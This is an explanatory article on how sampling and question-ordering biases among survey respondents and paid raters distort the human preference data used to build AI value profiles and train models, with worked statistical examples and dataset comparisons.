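# Sampling and ordering biases in the human answers used to build AI value profiles

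## What is a value profile, and what human answers is it built from?

A value profile describes what a person or group values. Researchers infer it from people's answers and use it to predict or steer the behaviour of an AI model, usually a large language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The answers come from opinion surveys, from people who score or compare AI responses, and from public consultations about how AI systems should behave.

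Sampling bias arises when the people who answer differ in their values from the target population, the people whose values the profile should describe. Ordering bias arises when an answer depends on what came before it, such as an earlier question or an earlier item in a rating task. Both matter because developers and governments act on the answers. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites public surveys that have shaped company policy on AI and survey results in US and UK policy documents. It also reviews 44 papers that used such surveys. The median sample was 607 people, and 14 of the papers claimed a representative sample, though they used the word "representation" inconsistently.

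### Whose values a profile describes

In its narrowest sense, a value profile is a short, plain-language description of the values behind one rater's judgements (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025, *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*). A researcher can ask the rater for it in a survey. Failing that, a language model can write it from a handful of the rater's past ratings. A second model then uses the description to predict how the same person would rate something new. In a wider sense, the term also covers a table of a country's answers to a values survey, or a list of principles from a public consultation.

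Sorensen and colleagues point out that modelling the spread of answers in a whole population requires many people to rate the same items, and that the result does not show who disagrees or why. Grouping people by age, sex or politics shows some of this, but it hides disagreement within each group and can lead to stereotyping. Profiles of individuals avoid both problems, and a researcher can combine them into a profile of a group. The combined profile describes the target population only if the individuals represent it in the right proportions.

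Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the arithmetic. A population's answers are a weighted mix of the answers of its groups:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is an answer, and *w* is the share of the population in group *g*. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of one but only 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. Support for option A in the population profile is then 50 per cent. A model that swapped the two groups' views would match that profile exactly but be wrong about both groups. If the sample is skewed so that 70 per cent of respondents come from the group that favours option A, support in the profile rises to 62 per cent, even though every respondent answered accurately.

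### Three sources of answers

Surveys ask people to state their opinions or values in general terms. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid studies. Respondents rated statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" on a slider from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", which the researchers stored as a number from 0 to 100. Most people agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter. They agreed far less about whether an AI should reflect their own values, where the average rating was 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

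In rating tasks, people evaluate actual AI responses. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and twenty prompts and ranked four candidate responses to each. One prompt was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later published it with criteria that participants had written and scored. The researchers infer a participant's values, such as her views on neutrality or welfare, from which response she put first and the reasons she gave, so she never has to state those views directly.

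Public consultations ask people to propose and endorse rules. In the best-documented case, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), American adults voted on statements such as "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements of their own. *AI Risk Prioritization*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes a June 2023 exercise in which 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public. OpenAI had agreed to respond to the exercise.

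These sources can yield different answers from the same people. Kirk and colleagues asked about the same attributes in the survey and again after each conversation with a model, and found only weak correlations between what people had said they wanted and what they rewarded. They allow that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain the gap. Part of it comes from the method itself, since a rating depends on the responses on offer. As Wu and Bodhwani note, nobody can choose a viewpoint that no candidate response contains. Consultations have the advantage of producing text that outsiders can read and dispute, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts with the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers.

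### How answers become model behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for training a model on comparisons. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent text and have it produce two or more responses to the same prompt. Raters pick the best response or rank them all. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of response that raters preferred. Finally, they train the language model further so that its responses earn high scores, usually while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. The reward model scores far more responses than the raters read, so any slant in the raters' choices carries over to prompts that no rater saw.

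Constitutional AI, a variant from the AI company Anthropic, starts from a written list of principles called the constitution. During training, a model judges responses against these principles, and its judgements replace much of the raters' work. Huang and colleagues used this method, so we can trace a single vote in their consultation through to a model.

### One vote, from recruitment to training

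The survey company PureSpectrum recruited the people who voted on the statement about marginalised communities. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, because the company's tracking tools did not cover it. They then screened out anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, citing a poll in which 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But if that figure is any guide to who passed the screen, about two in five adults had no chance of voting. Their absence could have changed the result if people who do not follow AI news want different things from AI, and a sample that excludes them cannot show whether they do.

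The consultation ran on Polis, an online platform where the pool of statements grows as people contribute, so what participants saw depended on when they joined. The first participants saw mainly the 21 "seed" statements that the researchers had supplied, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. Later participants drew from a pool that reached 275 statements after moderation. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since only the first few voters were more likely to see them. That argument is fair for votes but weaker for the statements participants wrote, because early participants had to vote 30 times, or on everything available, before writing their own, and so wrote just after reading the seeds.

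Order also matters within each session. Participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each by the paper's count, so a typical person judged about one in eight of the final statements. (The paper gives 1,002 participants, but the two opinion groups in its figure add up to 1,094, which fits the average better.) One voter might see the statement about marginalised communities just after one on free speech, while another might see it just after one on racist language. If the earlier statement changes how people read the later one, the two voters are answering slightly different questions.

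The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training could not achieve, such as having the AI report illegal activity, and reworded other statements. A clustering algorithm sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated share agreeing in one group multiplied by the estimated share agreeing in the other. A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 60 per cent in the smaller would score 0.57 and miss the effective cut-off of 0.723, even though about 83 per cent of all participants would agree with it.

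*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. The multiplication softens that by giving a dissenting group something close to a veto. But the groups consist only of people who took part, so a viewpoint can't block a statement if nobody who holds it joined. The researchers chose the cut-off for a practical reason, to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. After merging similar statements, they trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, so the votes indirectly influenced how the first model responds.

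Participants in each study did the tasks in a fixed order. In PRISM, they completed the survey before talking to any model, so they had already considered how much factuality or creativity matters before scoring a response. In OpenAI's study, they ranked the four responses before scoring criteria for a good one. Either order may be sensible, but because it never varied within a study, researchers cannot tell from the answers alone whether the first task influenced the second. PRISM's data also come from a single month, 22 November to 22 December 2023.

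### Random error and bias

Survey researchers separate two ways in which an estimate can miss the truth. The textbook account in Bit by Bit's *3.3 The total survey error framework* asks the reader to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. The results would scatter, and that scatter is random error, or variance. The gap between their average and the true value is bias. The two combine in a simple way:

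average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose half of a population wants chatbots to refuse a certain kind of request. A random sample of 1,000 people will typically miss that figure by about 1.6 percentage points, all of it random error. If the 1,000 are instead drawn at random from a website where 56 per cent of users want refusal, the typical miss is 6.2 points. Recruiting 100,000 users of the same website reduces it only to 6.0, because a larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. The larger survey is arguably worse, because its narrow margin of error makes readers more confident in the result.

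A slightly biased survey can be more accurate than an unbiased one with more scatter, so researchers shouldn't accept unlimited scatter to avoid bias. An unbiased survey of 100 people typically misses by 5 points, while a survey of 1,000 with a bias of 2 points misses by about 2.5. Bit by Bit also argues for weighing bias and scatter together.

Question order can produce either kind of error. If every respondent meets the same leading question first, their later answers may all shift the same way, which is bias. If each respondent gets a random order, the shifts differ from person to person.

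### Who answers, and what they are led to say

The total survey error framework also sorts errors by where they arise. Errors of representation concern who answers, while errors of measurement concern the gap between a person's answer and what the researcher wanted to learn from it. Pennay (2014), in *Introducing the Total Survey Error framework*, describes representation and measurement as two halves that must be combined to draw a conclusion about a target population. Reducing one kind of error does not correct the other, so a survey with a perfect sample can still produce wrong results if its questions are misleading.

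Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, applied the framework to labelling, the work of categorising or scoring content to train AI models. They attribute selection bias to a correlation between how inclined people are to take part and how inclined they are to give a certain answer. A cyclist angry about cars in bike lanes may be keener than most people to label photographs of possible violations, and quicker to see a violation in them. On measurement, they describe a four-step process in which people understand the question, search their memory, form a judgement and fit it to the options. People often have no settled opinion to retrieve, so they form one on the spot, and whatever they have just read can influence it. A very hateful post may make the next one seem mild. Eckman and her co-authors expect RLHF to be more exposed to both problems than labelling photographs of cats, because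 it asks people for their opinion on which response is better.

In labelling, unlike in surveys, researchers choose the items as well as the people, and this difference matters for value profiles. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a conference course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), compares the two roughly as follows.

| Source of error | In a survey | In a rating or labelling task |
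|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the question capture the concept? | Does the label reflect the concept? |
| Measurement error | Effects of the interviewer | Effects of the rater |
| Coverage | People missing from the contact list | Missing raters, and missing items |
| Sampling | Which people to invite | Which raters to employ, and which items to show them |

OpenAI's study shows why the table includes the choice of items. The company acknowledged that its pre-selected prompts shaped the feedback. This effect is separate from the selection bias caused by requiring participants to read English.

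Classical measurement theory needs an adjustment before it suits values, because it assumes a true answer and treats departures from it as error. Two people who disagree about whether a remark is offensive may both be reporting their views correctly. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a rating into several parts. One is the rater's own stable reading of the item, which is not error. The others are the item's difficulty, the rater's general habits (such as strictness), and temporary conditions such as fatigue or distraction.

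They tested the idea on 500 items for which four people had judged whether one sentence follows from another and reviewed the judgements two months later. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, against 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between rounds). When they counted only judgements that the rater later rejected, the variation between items fell to 0.05 and the variation between raters rose to 1.19. Four raters are very few, and the task was logical inference rather than values. Still, the main source of variation in errors changed from the items to the raters when the researchers took each rater's own considered view, rather than the group's consensus, as the truth.

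## Who answers the surveys and rating tasks, and who is missing?

Most of the answers behind value profiles come from opt-in panels or labelling vendors, and few come from a random sample of the population. On an opt-in panel such as Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), people open an account, see the paid studies they qualify for and choose which to take. Aggregators such as Prime Panels pool the members of several market-research panels and sell access to them. With a labelling vendor, an AI developer specifies how many raters it wants, in which countries and with what mix of ages, and the vendor hires, trains and pays them.

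### How recruitment selects people

Panels are small compared with the populations they stand in for. Prolific's active pool was 101,954 people in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). That is fewer than one American adult in 2,000 and roughly one British adult in 1,000. The pool is sparser elsewhere, and Kirk and colleagues found that workers outside the United States and United Kingdom were mostly in Europe and North America. To recruit the rest of PRISM's participants, they set up separate studies in 33 countries, requiring only that each country had more than one eligible worker.

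Language narrows the pool further. PRISM admitted only English speakers. Even projects that collect answers in other languages can end up requiring English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Meta, describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset whose raters in France, Italy and Brazil had to be native speakers of the local language. The vendor also screened them for some English, because the instructions were in English and its managers audited raters' written explanations in English. In Brazil or Italy, the English requirement probably favours people with more schooling.

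Pay affects who finds the work worthwhile. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, while Community Alignment's vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. People with well-paid jobs and little free time are unlikely to take part for £9 an hour. American MTurk workers have told researchers that they wouldn't give up the flexibility of the work for less than $25 an hour, which suggests that the platform attracts people who highly value choosing their own hours.

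Researchers then filter for quality. On MTurk, clients approve or reject each task a worker completes, and many admit only workers with a long record of approvals. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) required at least 500 completed tasks and a 95 per cent approval rate. Of the 1,100 people who responded, the researchers dropped 263, most of them for failing attention checks. Among the 837 who remained, 62.1 per cent were aged 25 to 34 and two-thirds were men. Only 0.6 per cent, or about five people, were 65 or over. Without an unfiltered group for comparison, we can't tell whether the filtering caused that skew, but the 500-task minimum did exclude newcomers and occasional workers.

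Experienced workers have also seen many of the questions before. In a sample of MTurk workers with at least 100 completed tasks and 95 per cent approval, 61 per cent had already seen the trolley dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. On Prime Panels, 11 per cent had. People are usually more willing to make the sacrifice by diverting a trolley than by pushing someone in front of one, and prior exposure reduced that difference. An MTurk worker's answer to a moral dilemma may therefore be practised rather than intuitive.

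Attention checks can remove some groups of people at higher rates than others. In the same comparison, about a third of the Prime Panels members failed a short vocabulary screen. Those who failed were more likely than those who passed to be Black (13.5 against 7.3 per cent), to have a household income under $20,000 (24.2 against 15.6) and to be born-again Christians (42.0 against 28.9). These figures are unreliable, because someone who answers a vocabulary question carelessly may also answer a question about income carelessly. The screen was justified, since only 45 per cent of those who failed it passed all four later attention checks, against 78 per cent of those who passed it. But researchers who remove a third of a sample should still check who was removed.

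Finally, most online studies close once they are full, which favours people who check the site often. Suppose a panel has 1,000 members who log in every day and 4,000 who log in one day in ten. A study that fills within a day is visible to all 1,000 frequent users but only about 400 of the others. If everyone who sees it is equally likely to take part, frequent users make up 71 per cent of the sample but 20 per cent of the panel. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* reports a similar pattern. Its sample differed only modestly from the Prolific pool on most demographic measures, but people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were under-represented in all three countries, which a demographic comparison alone would have missed. The hour at which a study opens also affects who takes part.

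### How the panels compare with national populations

The table compares people from MTurk and Prime Panels who passed the vocabulary screen with respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), which surveys a random sample of the US population. The figures date from 2019 or earlier, and panels change, so they are best used as a guide to the direction of the skew.

| | MTurk | Prime Panels | ANES |
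|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 43% | 34% |
| 60 or over | 4% | 26% | 33% |
| College degree or higher | 65% | 52% | 27% |
| Has children | 40% | 47% | 72% |
| Democrat | 44% | 34% | 33% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 39% | 17% | 13% |

The aggregated panel is closer to the national sample on every row, although its members are still much better educated and less likely to be parents. Other MTurk samples show a similar skew. The 984 workers in *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* were on average 19.9 years younger than a national sample. About half had completed college, compared with a quarter nationally, and 78.2 per cent had a job, compared with 49.4 per cent nationally.

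The gap in religion may matter most to studies of values. On questions about minority groups and public policy, MTurk workers expressed less prejudice and less conservative views than ANES respondents, and Prime Panels members fell in between. The gap in religion can also hide an ordering effect. Asking people for God's view of abortion before their own raised opposition to abortion by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale among Prime Panels members, but barely changed it among MTurk workers (0.06 points). A researcher who used only MTurk would have concluded that the order of those two questions did not matter.

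Prolific offers samples that match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, but larger samples can be less representative. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) sought a matched sample of 5,000 Americans and analysed answers from 4,927. The sample had too many people aged 25 to 44 and too few over 65, because the platform struggled to fill the rarer groups at that size. *SCOOTER* (2025) used Prolific workers without such matching to judge inputs altered to fool AI models. Most were younger than 40, the median age across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and South Africans were noticeably more common than in comparable Prolific studies.

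### Differences that remain after demographic adjustment

Researchers often try to correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, or by comparing people of the same age, sex and education. This works only if the 70-year-olds on a panel, for example, resemble other 70-year-olds in whatever the survey measures, and several studies suggest that they sometimes do not.

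Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer (2025), in *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents*, collected time diaries, in which people record how they spend a day, from 136 MTurk and 156 Prolific respondents and compared them with 468 diaries from the American Time Use Survey from the same period. Respondents from both platforms did less housework and care work than the national sample, travelled less, and spent more time at home and more time alone. MTurk respondents generally worked more than the national sample, while Prolific respondents had more leisure. These differences persisted after adjusting for demographics. The platform samples are small, and how people spend their time isn't a measure of what they value, but it could easily affect some judgements AI developers ask for. Someone who spends most days alone may have a different view of whether a chatbot should act as a companion, and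 someone who cares for a parent may judge advice about family duty differently.

The gap is larger for life satisfaction. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Are MTurk Participants as Happy as the Rest of Us?* describes a survey in which MTurk workers rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). The researchers analysed only the 933 people who saw this question first, so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. Their average was 5.3, compared with 6.9 in a national internet panel and 7.1 in Gallup's telephone poll, and demographics did not explain the difference. By comparison, people in the Gallup data who report a disability score about 0.9 points lower than everyone else. A reanalysis of an earlier study with a separate group of 366 MTurk workers also found an average of 5.3, against 6.8 in both comparison samples.

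They could only guess at the reason. One possibility is that people answer MTurk surveys as part of a working day, and people tend to be less happy at work. Differences between demographic groups, such as men and women, were similar in all three samples, although the MTurk gap was widest among people with low incomes. This matters for value profiles because a skewed panel might yield a roughly accurate difference between two groups but the wrong level for both, and a figure such as "60 per cent of people want this" depends on the level.

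Part of the gap in such studies comes from bad data rather than unusual people. The Association for Psychological Science's *MTurk Workers Are More Depressed* reports that 11 per cent of attentive MTurk workers met the criteria for major depression, against 3.6 per cent in a national health survey, but bots and demographic differences inflate comparisons of this kind. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality* found signs of careless or dishonest answers, with about 14 per cent of its MTurk respondents claiming to have a health condition that does not exist, against 0.5 per cent on KnowledgePanel, whose members the polling company Ipsos recruits by random sampling. After the researchers removed these people and weighted the rest, the MTurk sample still reported more anxiety than national estimates. KnowledgePanel members also differed from the country as a whole, reporting less fatigue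 and better cognitive function. Using surveys from 2017 and 2021, Qureshi, Edelen and colleagues found in *Comparing Data Collected on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to National Surveys* that quality checks generally made MTurk samples more representative, but differences in mental health persisted.

The evidence on political attitudes is more reassuring. When researchers put questions from the 2012 ANES to MTurk workers, the answers differed from the national sample's on most items, but most of the differences shrank considerably once they controlled for traits that are easy to measure. This can be consistent with the less reassuring evidence because political opinions tend to follow age, education and religion, which surveys can ask about, while whatever leads people to spend their free time answering paid surveys is harder to measure. Adjustment may therefore work reasonably well for a question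 about welfare spending and poorly for one about loneliness. Telling which case applies requires an outside benchmark for the same question.

### Three datasets, the same questions

PRISM, Community Alignment and OpenAI's 2025 consultation are among the more carefully documented attempts to collect preferences from a broad public.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | OpenAI's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
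| Who was eligible? | English-speaking adults on Prolific | People hired through a vendor in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with some English | People who could read English and met other criteria |
| Who took part? | 1,500 in the survey, of whom 1,396 went on to rate models | 3,603 raters | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US |
| What was balanced? | Age, ethnicity and gender in the UK and US; region, and gender where possible, elsewhere | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 | No matching reported, though the pool was varied in age, gender, race, education and AI use |
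| Who was absent? | People who speak no English or are not on Prolific | People who speak no English, and everyone outside the five countries | People who do not read English, and residents of most countries |

In PRISM, "representative" applies only to the UK and US samples, meaning they match simplified census figures on three traits, which do not include education, income, religion or politics. Prolific required at least 300 people per country to guarantee representativeness, and Kirk and colleagues used that as the minimum size for each sample. After collecting the data, they still found some skew against recent census figures and partly corrected it. Zhang and colleagues count 473 people in the balanced UK and US portion, fewer than a third of the participants.

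The researchers acknowledge that two large national samples tilt the dataset towards two Western countries that AI research already over-represents. For the rest of the world, they set quotas so that each region had a similar number of people, which kept Europe from dominating. But these quotas do not match each region's share of the world's population, so an average over all participants does not estimate world opinion. Overall, the sample still skews White, Western and educated, and towards people who know the technology. Only 10 per cent said they were not at all familiar with language models, and 84 per cent had used one directly or through another product.

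Zhang and colleagues worked with two separate groups. They first had the polling company YouGov ask 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries, which of four chatbot responses they preferred. They call these samples nationally representative, meaning that the samples matched each country on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. The preference dataset itself comes from the 3,603 raters whom the vendor hired. The researchers avoid the word "representative" for the balanced subset of these raters because it matches only on age, gender and ethnicity, although PRISM uses the word for the same level of matching.

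They also chose a different target population, asking the vendor to mirror the people who use generative AI in each country, as far as data allowed, rather than all adults. That is a reasonable target for a company that wants to serve its users, but it leaves out people who avoid AI or cannot get access to it, who may also be affected by it. The actual raters differed significantly from this target, and the balanced subset leaves out 1,388 of them, or 39 per cent. The vendor and researchers also removed more than 350 people who failed quality or performance checks, for example by repeatedly choosing an irrelevant response.

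Some raters contribute far more than others, which a headcount does not show. The median rater in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, while the busiest completed 249 conversations, nearly ten times as many. At two to four comparisons per conversation, that person made roughly 500 to 1,000 comparisons, or at most 0.4 per cent of the dataset's 233,319, so no single rater dominates. Older datasets were far more concentrated. Anthropic's 2022 collection of preferences about helpful and harmless responses contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, and Zhang and colleagues report that most of them came from just 28 people, who therefore averaged more than 3,000 each. If a developer trains a model on every comparison equally, the preferences of those 28 people count for more than those of the other 87 combined.

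OpenAI described its participant pool as diverse but small relative to the world's population, and did not call it representative. It listed the English requirement and "other criteria", which its announcement did not name, as sources of selection bias. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, which helped people who read English better than they write it, but not people who cannot read English. A third of participants lived in the US, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. The others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India and Kenya.

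The mix of participants affects how to read the main result. OpenAI compared participants' rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, and found agreement about 80 per cent of the time. If, hypothetically, Americans agreed 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 75 per cent, the sample would show 80 per cent agreement, but weighting the two groups by their share of the world's population would give about 76 per cent. Even the weighted figure would assume that the English readers in each country are typical of its population.

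### What laboratories disclose about their raters

Research papers from large laboratories now give some details about their paid raters. For example, Google's *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the advice that people would prefer in everyday dilemmas. Ten raters from a pool of 550 judged each dilemma, and the paper gives the number of ratings by nationality, age and gender. From these counts, Americans supplied about 55 per cent of the ratings, people from England 39 per cent, and all other nationalities 7 per cent. The researchers attribute this concentration to rater availability. People under 35 supplied only 16 per cent of the ratings, an age profile quite unlike MTurk's.

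The researchers report that raters' choices were consistent across these groups, which would make the skew less worrying. The figures largely support this, since most differences are a few percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was on empathy, where raters under 35 chose the more empathetic action 47 per cent of the time and older groups 41 or 42 per cent. But the test can compare only the groups that the researchers recorded. It treats everyone from outside the US and England as one group, so it cannot show whether Indian or Nigerian raters, if there were any, chose differently.

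Meta's account of Community Alignment is fuller, covering pay, screening, removals and how work was spread among raters. Its data also show which choices came from the same person. Anthropic's 2022 dataset does not show this, so outsiders cannot check whether its most active raters had unusual preferences. These disclosures cover particular datasets and experiments. None describes all the raters behind the companies' commercial chatbots, whose preferences affect far more people.

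## How can a skewed sample be detected and its error measured?

A skewed sample produces a wrong figure only if the people it over-represents answer differently from everyone else. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of adults would like a chatbot to answer medical questions without first telling them to see a doctor. Half the population belongs to group A, where 60 per cent would like this, and half to group B, where 30 per cent would, so the true figure is 45 per cent. If three-quarters of the respondents come from A, the survey result will be 52.5 per cent.

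The 7.5-point error is the product of two gaps. A's share of the sample is 25 points too high, and support in A is 30 points higher than in B (0.25 × 30 = 7.5). Neither gap depends on the number of respondents, so the error is the same with 1,000 people or a million. A simple random sample of *n* people typically misses the true figure by √(0.45 × 0.55 / *n*), which equals 0.075 when *n* is 44. The 1,000 skewed respondents are therefore about as accurate as 44 people chosen at random, and that is their effective sample size. (Counting their own random scatter as well brings it down to 42.)

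A real developer doesn't know the true figure and may not know that groups A and B exist, so researchers have to look for both gaps indirectly.

### Comparing the sample with known figures

Researchers usually start by comparing the sample's age, sex, education and other traits with figures from a census or a probability survey, which draws people at random from a list covering nearly everyone. In a random sample of 1,000, chance alone rarely moves a 50 per cent share by more than about 3 points, so a bigger gap suggests skew. The comparison works only if both sources define the trait the same way, since "some college" and "college degree" are easy to confuse.

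A sample can match the population on each trait separately and still be skewed. Suppose half of a population is under 45, half has a degree, and the two traits are unrelated. A sample of 1,000 should then contain 250 people of each combination. A sample with 400 young graduates, 100 young non-graduates, 100 older graduates and 400 older non-graduates matches the population exactly on both age and education. But it has fewer than half the older graduates it should have, and if they hold distinctive views, the sample's overall answers will be wrong. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added trait. Four age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and five ethnic groups make 160 combinations, which leaves about six people in each for a sample of 1,000. Researchers therefore have to choose the combinations that seem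 most likely to affect the answers.

In rating tasks, most raters see only a few of the items, so the pool of raters can match the census while many individual items reflect one group's view. Eckman and colleagues note in their conference course that large labelling projects often collect only about three labels per item. If groups A and B are equally common among the raters and items are assigned at random, all three raters will come from the same group for about one item in four. Checking the mix of raters on each type of item, such as prompts about religion, would at least show whether one group gave most of the ratings for that type.

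Respondents who match the population demographically may still differ from other people of their age and education. To test this, researchers include a few questions on other subjects for which the population's answers are already known, such as whether people voted or how satisfied they are with their lives. This is how researchers discovered the low life satisfaction of MTurk workers. The most useful benchmark questions are plausibly related to the values under study. For a survey about chatbots, how often people use AI is probably more informative than whether they own a car.

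Comparison with these benchmarks can reveal large errors even in reputable samples. Eckman and colleagues reproduce results from a 2016 Pew Research Center test that compared several online samples with 20 benchmarks. The average errors ranged from 5.8 to 8.1 percentage points. Pew's own American Trends Panel, which recruits by random sampling, had an average error of 7.8 points, higher than some opt-in samples. A probability survey is therefore an imperfect standard of comparison, and administrative records are better where they exist.

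### Looking for skew within the sample

One way to check a sample without outside figures is to compare early joiners with late joiners, or people who accepted the first invitation with those who needed a reminder or higher pay. The reasoning is that reluctant participants may resemble the people who never took part.

In the example, suppose that A's members respond faster and make up 90 per cent of the first 500 respondents and 60 per cent of the next 500. Support for direct answers would be 57 per cent in the first half and 48 per cent in the second. From that drop, the developer could infer that the overall figure of 52.5 per cent is probably too high, but not by how much. Even the second half overstates the true figure of 45 per cent, while extending the trend by another step would give 39 per cent, which is too low.

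Recruitment methods can also create differences between early and late participants. If a study fills its quota of older people last, its late participants will be older, so researchers should compare people of the same age. In Huang and colleagues' Polis consultation, late participants drew on a larger pool of statements, so a fair comparison would use only the statements that both early and late participants judged. A study that closes as soon as it is full has no reluctant participants to compare, unless its organisers hold back some places for people who ignored the first invitation. Even then, similar answers from early and late participants are only weak evidence that the sample isn't skewed, because the comparison leaves out people who never took part.

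In preference data, researchers should also count how many comparisons each rater completes, because equal numbers of raters can still produce a skewed sample. If a developer hires 50 raters from group A and 50 from group B, and each rater from A completes three times as many comparisons as each rater from B, A supplies 75 per cent of the data.

A simple formula turns unequal contributions into an effective number of raters. If rater *i* supplies *m* comparisons, it is

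$$\frac{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}$$

With 100 equally active raters, the effective number of raters is 100. If ten of them make 450 comparisons each and the other ninety make 50 each, it falls to 36. For Anthropic's 2022 preference data, where 28 of 115 people supplied most of the comparisons, the effective number can be no higher than about 85, and it is lower if activity also varied within the two groups. This number measures only how unevenly the comparisons are spread across raters. To find out whether the busiest raters want something different, a developer can compare their choices with other people's on the same items.

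### How a tiny correlation produces a large error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out in 2018 exactly how selection, sample size and disagreement combine to produce an error. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, a paper Meng co-wrote, used his identity to test three surveys:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

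The error is the sample average minus the population average, and it equals the product of three terms. The first, the data defect correlation ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the data include it. If people who prefer direct answers are more likely to take part, ρ is positive. The second term depends on *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample, and shrinks to zero when everyone takes part. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers. It is zero if everyone agrees, and for a yes-or-no question it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when opinion is evenly split.

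The identity follows from the definition of an average. Give each person in the population an answer *Y* and a marker *R*, which is 1 if the data include the answer and 0 if they don't. The average of *Y* among the people included minus the population average equals the covariance of *R* and *Y* divided by *f*. That covariance is ρ times σ times √(*f*(1 − *f*)), the standard deviation of *R*. Dividing by *f* gives the middle term above. The derivation requires no assumption about how people entered the sample, so the identity holds for any sample, whether random or opt-in.

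Suppose the 1,000 respondents in the example come from a country of 250 million adults. The middle term is then about 500, and σ is just under 0.5, so a 7.5-point error requires a ρ of only 0.0003. Nobody would notice a correlation that small in a chart, yet it is almost five times the typical size under random sampling, where ρ varies around zero by about one divided by the square root of the population. The effective sample size is roughly

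$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}$$

which again gives 44. Random sampling works well because it keeps ρ close to zero without anyone having to know what would otherwise make it larger.

If the developer recruits 250,000 people with the same mix of A and B, the middle term falls to about 32 but the error stays at 7.5 points, so the identity gives a ρ of 0.005. That is sixteen times as large as before, although recruitment is no more skewed. A change in ρ between surveys therefore does not by itself show that recruitment has got worse.

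### The test on vaccination surveys

Researchers can calculate ρ only when they know the true answer, which they rarely do for opinions. They did know it for COVID-19 vaccination, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley and colleagues compared the CDC's figures with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received at least one dose.

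| | Axios–Ipsos | Census Household Pulse | Delphi–Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of respondents | A panel recruited at random from postal addresses | Households with a known email address or mobile number | Active Facebook users |
| Typical size | 1,000 per wave | 75,000 per wave | 250,000 per week |
| Weighted on education and race? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Error in mid-May 2021 | 4.2 points | 14 points | 17 points |

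The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95 per cent confidence interval contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the two large surveys had narrow intervals that almost always missed it. In April, Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size was below 10. The CDC's count may be off, but even if it were 5 per cent too high or too low, Delphi–Facebook's estimate would still be between 14 and 20 percentage points too high.

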